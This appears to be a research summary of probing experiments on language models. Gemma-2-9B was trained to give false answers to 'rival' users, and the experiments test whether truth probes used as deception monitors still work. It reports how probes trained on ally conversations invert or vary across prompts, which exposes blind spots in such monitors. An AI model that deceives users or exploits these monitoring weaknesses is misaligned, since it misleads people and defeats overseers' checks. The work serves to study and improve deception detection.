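Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival in the test a false answer. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. Chance is 0.5, so the probe ranked nearly every pair of true and false cases in reverse order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth after the model learned to deceive. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from separating the truth from the answer the model was trained to give.

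In earlier layers, the ally-trained probe also ranked rival conversations correctly, possibly because the model had not yet computed its answer there, so the probe had only the bit to read. The reversal did not occur in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-trained probes still had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97.

Jayabahu did not test whether the model uses what the probes read, and notes that the successful probe may read a retained copy of the bit from the prompt. The model must have used the bit at some point to give a rival the opposite answer. But at the final layer only the output step remains, and it requires the answer, not the bit. The retained bit is therefore a plausible example of an unused copy at that layer, although only editing it there could confirm this.

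Training a new probe for each setting can create a similar problem. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of its system prompt, without changing the weights. New probes trained on ally conversations for each version had AUROCs for truth in rival conversations ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a separate reference prompt ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally conversations. A researcher who looked only at the new probes could have concluded that some prompts made the model hide the truth.

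Whether a detector should read the copy that the model uses depends on the detector's purpose. A retained copy of the true bit is misleading for predicting the model's answer, because the model gives rivals the opposite answer. The same copy is useful for catching false answers, because a monitor can compare it with what the model says. The ally-trained probe is unreliable for both purposes because its score tracks different things in different settings. Adding more ally conversations to the test set would not reveal this, because the true bit and the prescribed answer agree in all of them.
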